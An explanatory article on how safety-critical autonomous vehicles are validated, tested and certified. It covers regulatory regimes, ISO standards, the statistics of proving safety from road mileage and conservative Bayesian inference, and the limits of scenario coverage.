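# Validating, testing and certifying safety-critical autonomous AI

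## What it means to validate, test and certify an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that makes its own decisions and carries them out without a person controlling or supervising each one. Examples include driverless taxis and machines that inspect mines from the air or follow cables along the seabed. Many of these systems take actions that Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call safety-critical, meaning that a failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Someone therefore has to judge whether the machine is safe enough before it is used around people. Engineers have long had methods for judging the safety of brakes, signalling systems and aircraft software, but these methods mostly assume that people first wrote down what the machine should do and then built it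 to do that. This assumption does not fit a self-driving car well.

In a car, the autonomous system is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving. That task covers steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5 the system drives without human help, though at level 4 it does so only under limited conditions.

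Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists the kinds of limits an ODD may include, such as weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain roads or traffic. Any claim about the safety of a level 4 car applies only to its ODD, so good evidence from dry, wide streets in Arizona supports few conclusions about driving in Edinburgh in sleet. The car must also detect when it is leaving its ODD and respond appropriately, usually by reaching a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop. An iced-over sensor can require the same response as a wrong turn out of the permitted district.

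### A cyclist at a junction

Suppose a driverless car is about to turn across a cycle lane. Its specification requires it to detect any cyclist within 40 metres and let that cyclist pass before it turns.

Verification means checking that the car meets this specification. Engineers can review the code, measure the distance at which the sensors detect a bicycle, or prove mathematically that the control logic never starts a turn while a detected cyclist is inside the limit. If the car detects cyclists at 43 metres and always waits for those within 40, it passes.

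Validation means checking that the car is fit for the real junction, which includes questioning the specification itself. Suppose the specification lets the car turn across a cycle lane when no cyclist is within 40 metres, and the turn takes four seconds. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second needs eight seconds to cover 40 metres, so the rule works. But someone coming downhill on an electric bicycle at 12 metres per second, and 45 metres away when the car begins to turn, arrives after 3.75 seconds, while the car is still across the lane. The car met its specification, so checking it against the specification would not have revealed that the 40-metre threshold was wrong.

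For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. A criterion might be no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics. To argue that the car meets it, the manufacturer sets a validation target, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. Working out how many hours are enough is a difficult statistical problem.

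Testing serves both verification and validation. It might involve a dummy cyclist on a track, thousands of simulated approaches, or months on public roads with a person ready to intervene. Any test establishes only what happened in the runs performed, and conclusions about other runs are inferences. Simulation requires a further inference, from the model to the physical machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. Some of these appeared satisfactory in simulation until trials on a physical testbed revealed hardware limitations.

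Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. Fisher and colleagues describe it as an independent body's check against regulations, and stress that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. If the regulation contains the 40-metre rule, the car at the junction can be certified and still hit the fast cyclist. It also matters what the examiner checks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) distinguishes an assessment of whether the product achieves the standard's objectives from an audit of whether the company's process does what it should, so a firm can pass the audit with a mediocre product.

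### Type approval and self-certification

Countries differ on who makes the formal statement. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, a public authority or a technical service working for it examines a vehicle design before sale and issues a certificate covering every vehicle of that type. The EU's 2022 regulation, since amended, covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The European Commission concluded that driving systems were too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so the maker must also document its safety management system (its processes for finding and controlling risks over the product's life), the traffic scenarios it considered and the results of its own validation. It must keep reporting safety data once the vehicles are in use.

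The United States has no type approval for vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve them in advance. Instead, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle complies with the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and the law requires it to take "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA's powers apply mostly afterwards. It has run its own compliance tests since 1968 and can seek civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation, and a manufacturer whose product has a safety defect must notify owners and provide a remedy. The standards must be practicable and objective, which works well for parts such as brake hoses and headlamps, but they are harder to apply to a car with no driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* concerns a research project on how 81 of the standards apply to new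 driverless designs.

In Europe, "certification" means that an outside body vouches for the maker's product, whereas in America the maker vouches for it and bears the consequences if it is wrong. The difference is smaller for automated driving than for brake hoses, because European authorities also have to rely heavily on the maker's own evidence.

The same division exists in international law. *Worldwide level*, from Connected Automated Driving, explains that two UN agreements, of 1958 and 1998, reflect the two systems. Countries that apply a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement accept type approvals granted under it. The agreement's text, reproduced by the European Commission (2015), describes self-certification as the only generally known alternative to type approval. The 1998 Agreement, to which the United States belongs, instead produces global technical regulations. Each country puts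 these through its own rule-making and gives written reasons if it decides it cannot adopt one, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, expects these rules to narrow the gap between approval and self-certification (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

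### Absence of unreasonable risk

Engineers and regulators define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, since no car is free of risk. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. What makes a risk unreasonable is less settled. FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated driving, gives two definitions. Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable if its overall level, for occupants and other road users together, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. ISO defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context according to society's valid moral concepts.

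The ISO and European definitions can give different answers. Suppose that over some very large distance, human drivers would kill eight vehicle occupants and two cyclists, while an automated fleet would kill three occupants and four cyclists. Counting only deaths, the total falls from ten to seven, so the fleet's overall risk has not increased under the European wording. But cyclists, who gain nothing from riding in the cars, die at twice the rate. The ISO definition leaves society to decide whether that is acceptable, without specifying who speaks for society or how to measure the answer. The European comparison is easier to quantify, but it needs a fair benchmark for human driving on the same streets and in the same kind of service.

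### Harm from a fault, and harm without one

Car makers divide the hazards between two standards. The first, the functional safety standard ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera cable that works loose or a braking command that the computer loses. Malfunctions may be random hardware failures, such as a dead memory chip, or systematic failures, such as a programming error. Engineers work out how a malfunction could affect the whole vehicle, set safety goals, and assign each goal an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply.

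Suppose the camera works and the software runs as written, but the car fails to detect the cyclist because the sun is low behind her. ISO 26262 offers little help here because it assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers such failures. It addresses two kinds of weakness in a system that works as built. An insufficiency of specification is a missing or inadequate requirement, like the 40-metre rule. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range.

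Either weakness can have no effect for years until some condition on the road triggers it. In one example from ISO, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's poor recognition is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition. The braking leads to harm only in combination with something else, such as a lorry following too closely. SOTIF work therefore consists largely of looking for such combinations. Engineers evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know about, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and keep watching for new ones after release. They can count the known scenarios but can only argue that few unknown ones remain.

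ISO places the shortcomings of AI-based algorithms under this second standard. It notes that weak perception, sensitivity to small changes in sensor input and unexpected decisions are a particular concern in systems that use machine learning.

### Why learned components break the chain

Classical safety engineering follows the V-model, which ISO 26262 uses as its reference process. Engineers work down the left side of the V, breaking the requirements for the vehicle into requirements for subsystems and then for individual pieces of software, and they write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right side, testing each piece against its own requirements, then the assembled subsystems, then the whole vehicle. The model's great strength is traceability. If a test fails, an engineer can trace the failure to a requirement and to the lines of code that should have met it.

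Machine learning removes a link at the bottom of the V. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to the way a learned component imitates a relation between inputs and outputs that it picked up from data and that no engineer modelled explicitly. To implement the requirement "detect every pedestrian" by hand, a programmer would need a description of a pedestrian. It might begin with an upright figure on two legs, but it would also have to cover wheelchair users, a child on her father's shoulders and a man carrying a mattress, and no such description would be complete. Developers therefore train a network on many labelled pictures and check how often it agrees with the labels on pictures it has not seen before. Because the pictures are examples rather than a definition, there is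 no complete specification against which to verify the network's response to a new pedestrian. Specifications can be incomplete even for road signs, which authorities publish in catalogues; ISO gives the example of an uncommon sign that nobody included. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) identifies the lack of clear, usable requirements as a significant bottleneck for verification.

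Some familiar measures of test quality also become uninformative. Branch coverage, for example, is the percentage of a program's decision branches that a test has executed. In ordinary software, a low figure indicates untested behaviour. But a typical image-recognition network performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute nearly all of its code. The network distinguishes a cyclist from a lamp post using millions of learned numbers, which branch coverage does not measure.

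Fisher and colleagues point out that current certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that can all be identified beforehand and will not change over the system's life. That is reasonable for a lift, but on a city street, new vehicles, road layouts and habits among road users keep appearing. A component that goes on learning in service may also change its own behaviour.

Even if a system stops learning before release, its maker will want to release improvements. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla runs a network silently in customers' cars and uses more than 200 triggers to pick out moments when the network may be wrong. The company adds those cases to its data, retrains the network, tests it and sends it out again. With hand-written code, an engineer can often confine a change to one function and retest what depends on it. Retraining adjusts the learned numbers throughout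 the network, so a network that gets better at recognising cyclists towing trailers could get slightly worse at recognising prams. The evidence for the old version therefore does not automatically apply to the new one. The EU regulation partly addresses this by requiring an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, so that an inspector can check which version the certificate covers.

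Specialists disagree about how much has to change. Topcu and colleagues call for a major rethink of assurance rather than the reuse of existing practice, and Farrell and colleagues still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Farrell and colleagues also describe a trade-off for designers: systems that reason with explicit rules are often easier to verify, while learned ones typically cope better with scale. Regulators seem less concerned. Japan gathered views from governments and industry on "end-to-end" driving, in which learning covers the whole path from sensors to controls. GlobalAutoRegs reports a common view that the existing UN framework, R185, generally applies and that such systems need no special treatment. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a rule that requires a maker to show safe behaviour can apply to any kind of software but leaves the maker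 to find the evidence, which is the part researchers consider difficult. The Japanese summary also lists root-cause analysis and retraining among the topics under discussion.

### What each discipline has to supply

Validating, testing and certifying an autonomous system draws on several professions, which do not all mean the same thing by evidence. Statisticians estimate how often the system fails and how certain that estimate is. Computer scientists prove, where possible, that a stated property holds in every case their model covers. Safety engineers write a safety case, a document that uses such results to argue for a claim about a particular car in a particular place. The law must set duties, including who must report a failure and who is responsible for it. Ethicists and specialists in responsible research and innovation must find a threshold of risk that the people exposed to it could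 regard as legitimate.

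## The RAND mileage calculation: how far a car must drive to prove it is safe

The most direct way to learn how often a machine fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. This works well for a machine that fails every few weeks, but two papers published in 1993 showed that a machine that must almost never fail would need a longer test than anyone could run.

Both papers dealt with computers of the kind that fly aircraft. Civil airliners were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of suffering such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability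 of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see a flight computer fail if it had a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait would still be 114 years, and the equipment was so expensive that budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

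Testers usually repair software as they go, and reliability growth models extrapolate from the resulting improvement. Butler and Finelli tried one of these models on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. When they extended that trend to the aviation target, they found that the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. Progress slows because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults cause failures less often. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

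They also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. For an observer with no prior opinion about the system, t hours without a failure give only an even chance of another t hours without one. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand. An observer who wants to trust the system for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe it is that reliable before the test begins.

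In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and cheaper computers had already moved it by making very long simulated tests feasible. But such tests raise doubts about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each test as passed or failed is correct.

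### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, applied the same kind of reasoning to cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving, so a self-driving car could fail some 270 times as often as the airliner's computer is allowed to and still match human drivers.

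Let F be the chance of a fatality in any one mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a fatality is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ, provided that F never changes and that one mile has no influence on the next. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below F chooses n so that a car with rate F would rarely get through unscathed:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

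With F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and C = 95%, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Because F is tiny, n is very close to 3/F at this confidence level. Showing that something happens less than once in a given distance therefore requires driving about three times that distance without it happening.

Here, 95% confidence means that a car with the human fatality rate, or a worse one, would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver. Over 275 million miles, a car exactly as safe as a human driver would kill three people on average. A car twice as safe would still pass only about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

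Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for tests in which failures occur. If the car kills one person during the test, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, a tester has to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

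Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better car about 43. Chance alone typically shifts a count of 43 by six or seven either way, so a gap of 11 is barely enough to rule out luck at the 95% level. Even then, the test would miss the improvement half the time, and reducing that to one time in five takes 11 billion miles. Halving the improvement being tested for roughly quadruples the distance required. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

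Injuries and crashes are easier to study because they are more common than deaths, at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take about 161 million miles, less than the 271 million that Waymo's cars have now driven without a driver. But fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still do badly in the rare high-speed ones.

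All these figures treat the human death rate as fixed and known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human benchmark and lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

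### Giving credit for what is known beforehand

The RAND calculation ignores what an assessor knows about a car before it drives its first mile. A car with a carefully verified emergency-stop system and a car built in a hurry both need 275 million miles. An assessor using Bayesian statistics can distinguish between them by starting with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible fatality rates, and updating it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when the test produces no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

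Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, then finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended CBI to driverless car testing, including tests in which some failures occur.

In their example, a company aims to build a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, with an engineering goal, ε, of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before the car goes onto public roads, the assessor has some confidence θ, say 90%, that the company has met this goal. The assessor also accepts a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁵ on the true rate, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. The claim to be supported is only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with a rate no higher than p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸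 deaths per mile.

The assessor has not said how the 90% is spread over the rates that meet the goal, or where the other 10% lies, so infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the least favourable prior puts all the belief on two rates. If the car has killed nobody during the test, 90% is on ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and 10% is on a rate just above p, the highest rate the claim allows. A car just above p is the hardest failing car to detect, because a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone during the test.

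After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is the good one, and the 95% target means odds of 19 to 1. To raise the odds that far, the clean record must be about 2.1 times (19/9) as likely for the good car as for the bad one. That ratio grows with distance and reaches 2.1 at about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a prior confidence of 10%, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. The formula gives the other rows of this table.

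| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts at 95% confidence already believes what the road test was supposed to show, while one who starts at 90% uses 69 million miles to gain five percentage points. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

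After one death, applying the theorem to the same claim with the same 90% prior gives about 1.56 billion miles instead of 69 million. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% probability at the lower bound of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost inconceivable, so the death counts as strongly as possible against the car being good. The lower bound made no difference when there were no deaths, but now raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the distance to about 920 million miles. It seems uncomfortable that the answer should depend on a number far too small for any test to check.

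Zhao and colleagues also considered 43 deaths, roughly the number the RAND test for a 20% improvement would produce. With that many deaths, CBI requires 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion. They defend the difference as a consequence of keeping optimistic assumptions out of the prior.

The method is more useful when a less strict safety target is acceptable. For a vehicle on a restricted industrial site, the claim might be at most one failure per 1,000 miles and the goal one per 10,000. With a 90% prior, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, while the RAND method requires two or three times as many.

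### Where a 90% prior could come from

A driving system built on machine learning offers little basis for such confidence, because there is no complete specification to verify it against. Zhao and colleagues therefore look for it mainly in a separate safety subsystem, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Engineers can keep this subsystem simple, write it without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods. The assessor can then check what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after long use. Simulation without failures could raise the confidence further.

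Driverless cars have almost no such history. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for an observer who starts out ignorant. After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a 90% chance requires eight successes out of eight. Here a success is a car with a fatality rate a hundred times below the human one, and confirming a single such car by the RAND method would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles. The assessor must also judge whether the new system is similar enough to the old ones to count with them, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software systems.

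Verification also has gaps, because a proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out the cause of an accident, and a monitor can stop the car only for dangers it detects. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. An assessor would need those figures to estimate the probability that a proved property is true.

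CBI prevents the statistical step from adding optimism, but it cannot correct for an assessor who was overconfident at the start. Lowering the assessor's initial confidence from 90% to 80% more than doubles the required mileage, and two experts seem unlikely to agree on the figure that closely. Which prior is conservative also depends on what is being estimated. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not the one that gives the highest expected fatality rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using either in place of the other produces results that are too favourable.

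### Constant rates and independent miles

Both methods assume that every mile carries the same chance of a fatality, independent of the miles before it. In real driving, the risk varies and is correlated across miles. Rain lasts for hours, and cars that share software also share its faults, so if one of them mishandles a junction, the rest probably will too.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt that the miles are independent. They add a second unknown to the model, the chance that one failure directly follows another. When this chance exceeds the overall failure rate, failures come in clusters. If the assessor gives any probability to clustering, failure-free driving first raises the worst-case confidence and eventually lowers it. This happens because a system whose failures come in long bursts can also go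 a very long time between bursts without failing, and the longer the clean record, the better it fits such a gap.

A few isolated failures can help in this model, because they are hard to reconcile with a failure-free run that never ends. Confidence can then approach certainty with enough further driving, though each failure greatly increases the distance required, and clustered failures increase it more than isolated ones.

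This is a worst case, and an assessor can make it less plausible by showing that the test miles matched the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. A million miles in the Arizona sun come closer to one long quiet spell than a million miles spread over winters, rush hours and roadworks do.

### A new version or a new city

A constant failure rate also requires that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Developers change the software throughout testing, and Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a fatality would require a redesign, which could make the earlier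 data obsolete.

On the strictest view, miles driven before a software update don't count as evidence that the updated car is safe. The hundred cars in the RAND example cover about 22 million miles a year, so a company that released a new version every month would collect fewer than 2 million miles on each. The company could argue that earlier miles still count because an unchanging safety subsystem largely determines how safe the car is, even when the learned software changes. But new driving software leads to different kinds of emergencies, which the subsystem may not handle even if it handled the earlier ones.

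Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of one software version's mileage an assessor can count towards the next. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles of the earlier example, and the company now wants to make the same claim for version B. The mileage B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A. If the assessor is certain, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The same figures apply if the same software moves from city A to city B.

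Version B needs 170 million miles, though version A needed only 69 million with no earlier miles to draw on, because A had a 90% prior of its own, while the assessor knows only that B is probably no worse than A. Surprisingly, beyond a certain point, additional clean miles on A increase the distance that B must drive. An extremely good record for A supports the possibility that A is nearly perfect and B is not, without showing that B is safe.

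Miles driven before a change still provide some evidence of safety, but only if the company can argue that the change did no harm. That argument needs evidence other than the mileage, such as regression tests (repeats of tests the old version passed) or simulation of the new version before release. The company can also limit exposure to any new faults by giving the new version to a few cars first.

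### Disengagements

Because deaths are so rare, researchers have also studied a more common event, the disengagement, in which a safety driver takes over from the car during a road test. California has required companies to report disengagements. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's figures, checked the forecasts against later results and corrected the models for their past errors. The forecasts were useful for planning further tests.

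Disengagement rates do not support a claim that the car is safe, because they measure the human as well as the machine. A nervous driver takes over when the car would have managed, and an inattentive one misses a danger that then passes by luck. As the car improves, drivers rarely need to intervene, so they tend to trust it more and watch the road less. The rate could therefore fall partly because drivers have become less attentive. Publishing the rate also gives companies a reason to lower it without making the roads safer. A firm could halve its disengagements by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

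Even with clean data, a downward trend over four years shows only that updates helped on average. The next version may still be worse than the last, and a model that extrapolates the trend cannot detect this until failures occur. Zhao and colleagues think growth models could supply the prior for a CBI argument if someone first removes the spurious takeovers from the logs, adds the dangers that drivers missed, and checks that the model's "99% confidence" statements have been right about 99% of the time.

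### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

Counting the right events may still not be enough if the log records them in too little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows each one or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard, but many logs would record only that it failed.

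When an assessor uses CBI to bound the total failure rate, the missing detail makes no difference while the monitor has a clean record, because the detailed and coarse logs require the same number of failure-free decisions. After a single failure, CBI is no longer cautious enough to make up for the missing detail, and an assessor with the coarse log regains confidence much sooner. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Regaining 95% confidence then takes some 10 trillion further correct decisions with the detailed log, about a thousand times as many as with the coarse log.

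This happens because the detailed log shows which kind of error the monitor made, and the coarse log does not. A good monitor of this design might raise false alarms but practically never miss a hazard, in which case one missed hazard is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The 10 trillion figure assumes that the assessor can set a small minimum rate, 10⁻¹⁵, for each kind of error. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two combined, a good monitor might be incapable of one kind, and a single error of that kind reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, however many successes follow. CBI gives the least favourable conclusion for a given set of evidence and a given model, and using the coarse log changes both.

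Salako and Muhammad suggest that an assessor who has only the coarse log consider every combination of failures it could represent. If the log records two failures, they could be two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. The assessor calculates the confidence for each combination and uses the lowest. This makes the assessment conservative again, but it may leave the assessor with no confidence at all. The numbers are illustrative because the paper does not translate a monitor's decisions into deaths per mile, and the results hold only between significant software updates.

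The alternative, keeping a better log, is difficult because when a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct, usually by simulation, what the car and the people around it would have done if the monitor had not braked. Using the method means accepting their conclusion as correct.

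## Scenario testing and simulation: what test coverage measures and what it misses

Most miles in a road test are uneventful. A car may follow a lorry for an hour before anyone cuts in front of it, and that hour gives engineers little evidence of how it would respond. In scenario testing, developers therefore stage difficult situations on purpose, mostly in simulation, where a crash does no damage and thousands of runs can be completed overnight. This can expose faults that would take years to appear in ordinary driving. Using the results to estimate how often the car will crash is much harder, and test coverage, the usual measure of progress, does not provide that estimate.

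### From a sentence to a single run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel et al., 2018) proposes describing scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead". A logical scenario turns that description into parameters and gives each one a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, such as a gap of 20 metres and the other car travelling 5 metres per second more slowly, so that a simulator can run it. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a concrete scenario with a pass/fail criterion, such as "no collision", a test case.

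Germany's publicly funded PEGASUS project built a complete method on these levels. Its 17 partners worked from 2016 to 2019 on motorway driving at automation levels 3 and 4. They converted recorded traffic into a common format, matched it to logical scenarios and stored those with their parameter ranges in a database. Most tests then ran in simulation. Others ran on proving grounds and real roads, partly because sensor models were still too weak. The results contributed to a written statement about the system's safety. A successor project, VV-Methods, studied driving on city streets until 2023.

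### Counting cut-ins

Suppose a tester describes a cut-in, one entry in the scenario catalogue, by the gap and the speed difference. Trying ten values of each gives 100 concrete scenarios. The outcome also depends on the automated car's own speed, how quickly the other car moves sideways, how hard it then brakes and how well the tyres grip. With ten values for each of these, the total is a million. At ten seconds a run, one computer working in real time would take 116 days. Four more parameters, such as the angle of the sun and the distance to the car behind, raise the total to 10 billion and the time to about 3,200 years.

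One way to reduce the number of runs is pairwise testing, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one run. This cuts the million runs to fewer than 200, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues reduce the number of tests by simplifying the cut-in scenario and concentrating on its difficult part. They describe each cut-in only by the gap and the speed difference, and assume that the car cutting in holds its speed and does not react. For each combination, they calculate how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a collision. If it is closing at 5 metres per second on a car 10 metres ahead, gentle braking of 1.25 metres per second squared is enough. If the closing speed is 9 metres per second and the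 gap is 5 metres, it must brake at 8.1 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. They compare these values with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins, discard the trivial and impossible cases, and sample 36 test cases from the rest, most densely where the required braking is hardest.

Liu and colleagues generalize from 36 cases to all cut-ins by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They extend each result to a region of similar cases around it, and the region is smaller for harder cases. In the cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure inside such a region to zero. The resulting confidence level therefore holds only if there is no narrow band of failures between the tested points, and testers would especially like to know whether such a band exists.

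### What a coverage figure measures

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, and the set can be almost anything. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues distinguished: how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits some category in the scenario catalogue. A catalogue can do well on one and badly on the other. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) scores methods of generating scenarios on six equally weighted features, including road types, vulnerable road users and regional traffic rules. Equal weights make the methods easier to compare, but the six features are not necessarily equally important in traffic.

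Even a simple count depends on choices that have little to do with the car. Suppose a tester has run all million cut-ins in the grid and reports 100% coverage. If a colleague then halves the spacing between values, the grid has 64 million points and the same tests cover 1.6% of it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give this arbitrariness as one reason coverage is a poor rule for deciding when to stop testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods for selecting parameter values lack a systematic way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

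The scenario catalogue may also be incomplete. In *SCEML*, a paper on a graphical language for writing scenarios, Schütt, Braun and colleagues (2021) concede that scenario testing, unlike formal verification, cannot claim to cover all inputs. A car that passes every scenario in the catalogue still has an unknown failure rate in situations outside it.

### From coverage to a failure rate

A failure rate requires one more ingredient, the operational profile. The ODD sets out the conditions in which the car may drive, and the profile adds how often each situation occurs there. Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario, θ, as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from that profile. If n logical scenarios divide up the whole ODD, then

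θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ,

where θᵢ is the chance of failure within scenario i and Opᵢ is the share of real driving that scenario i makes up. Coverage shows that a tester has looked at every term in the sum. It gives neither the size of θᵢ nor its weight.

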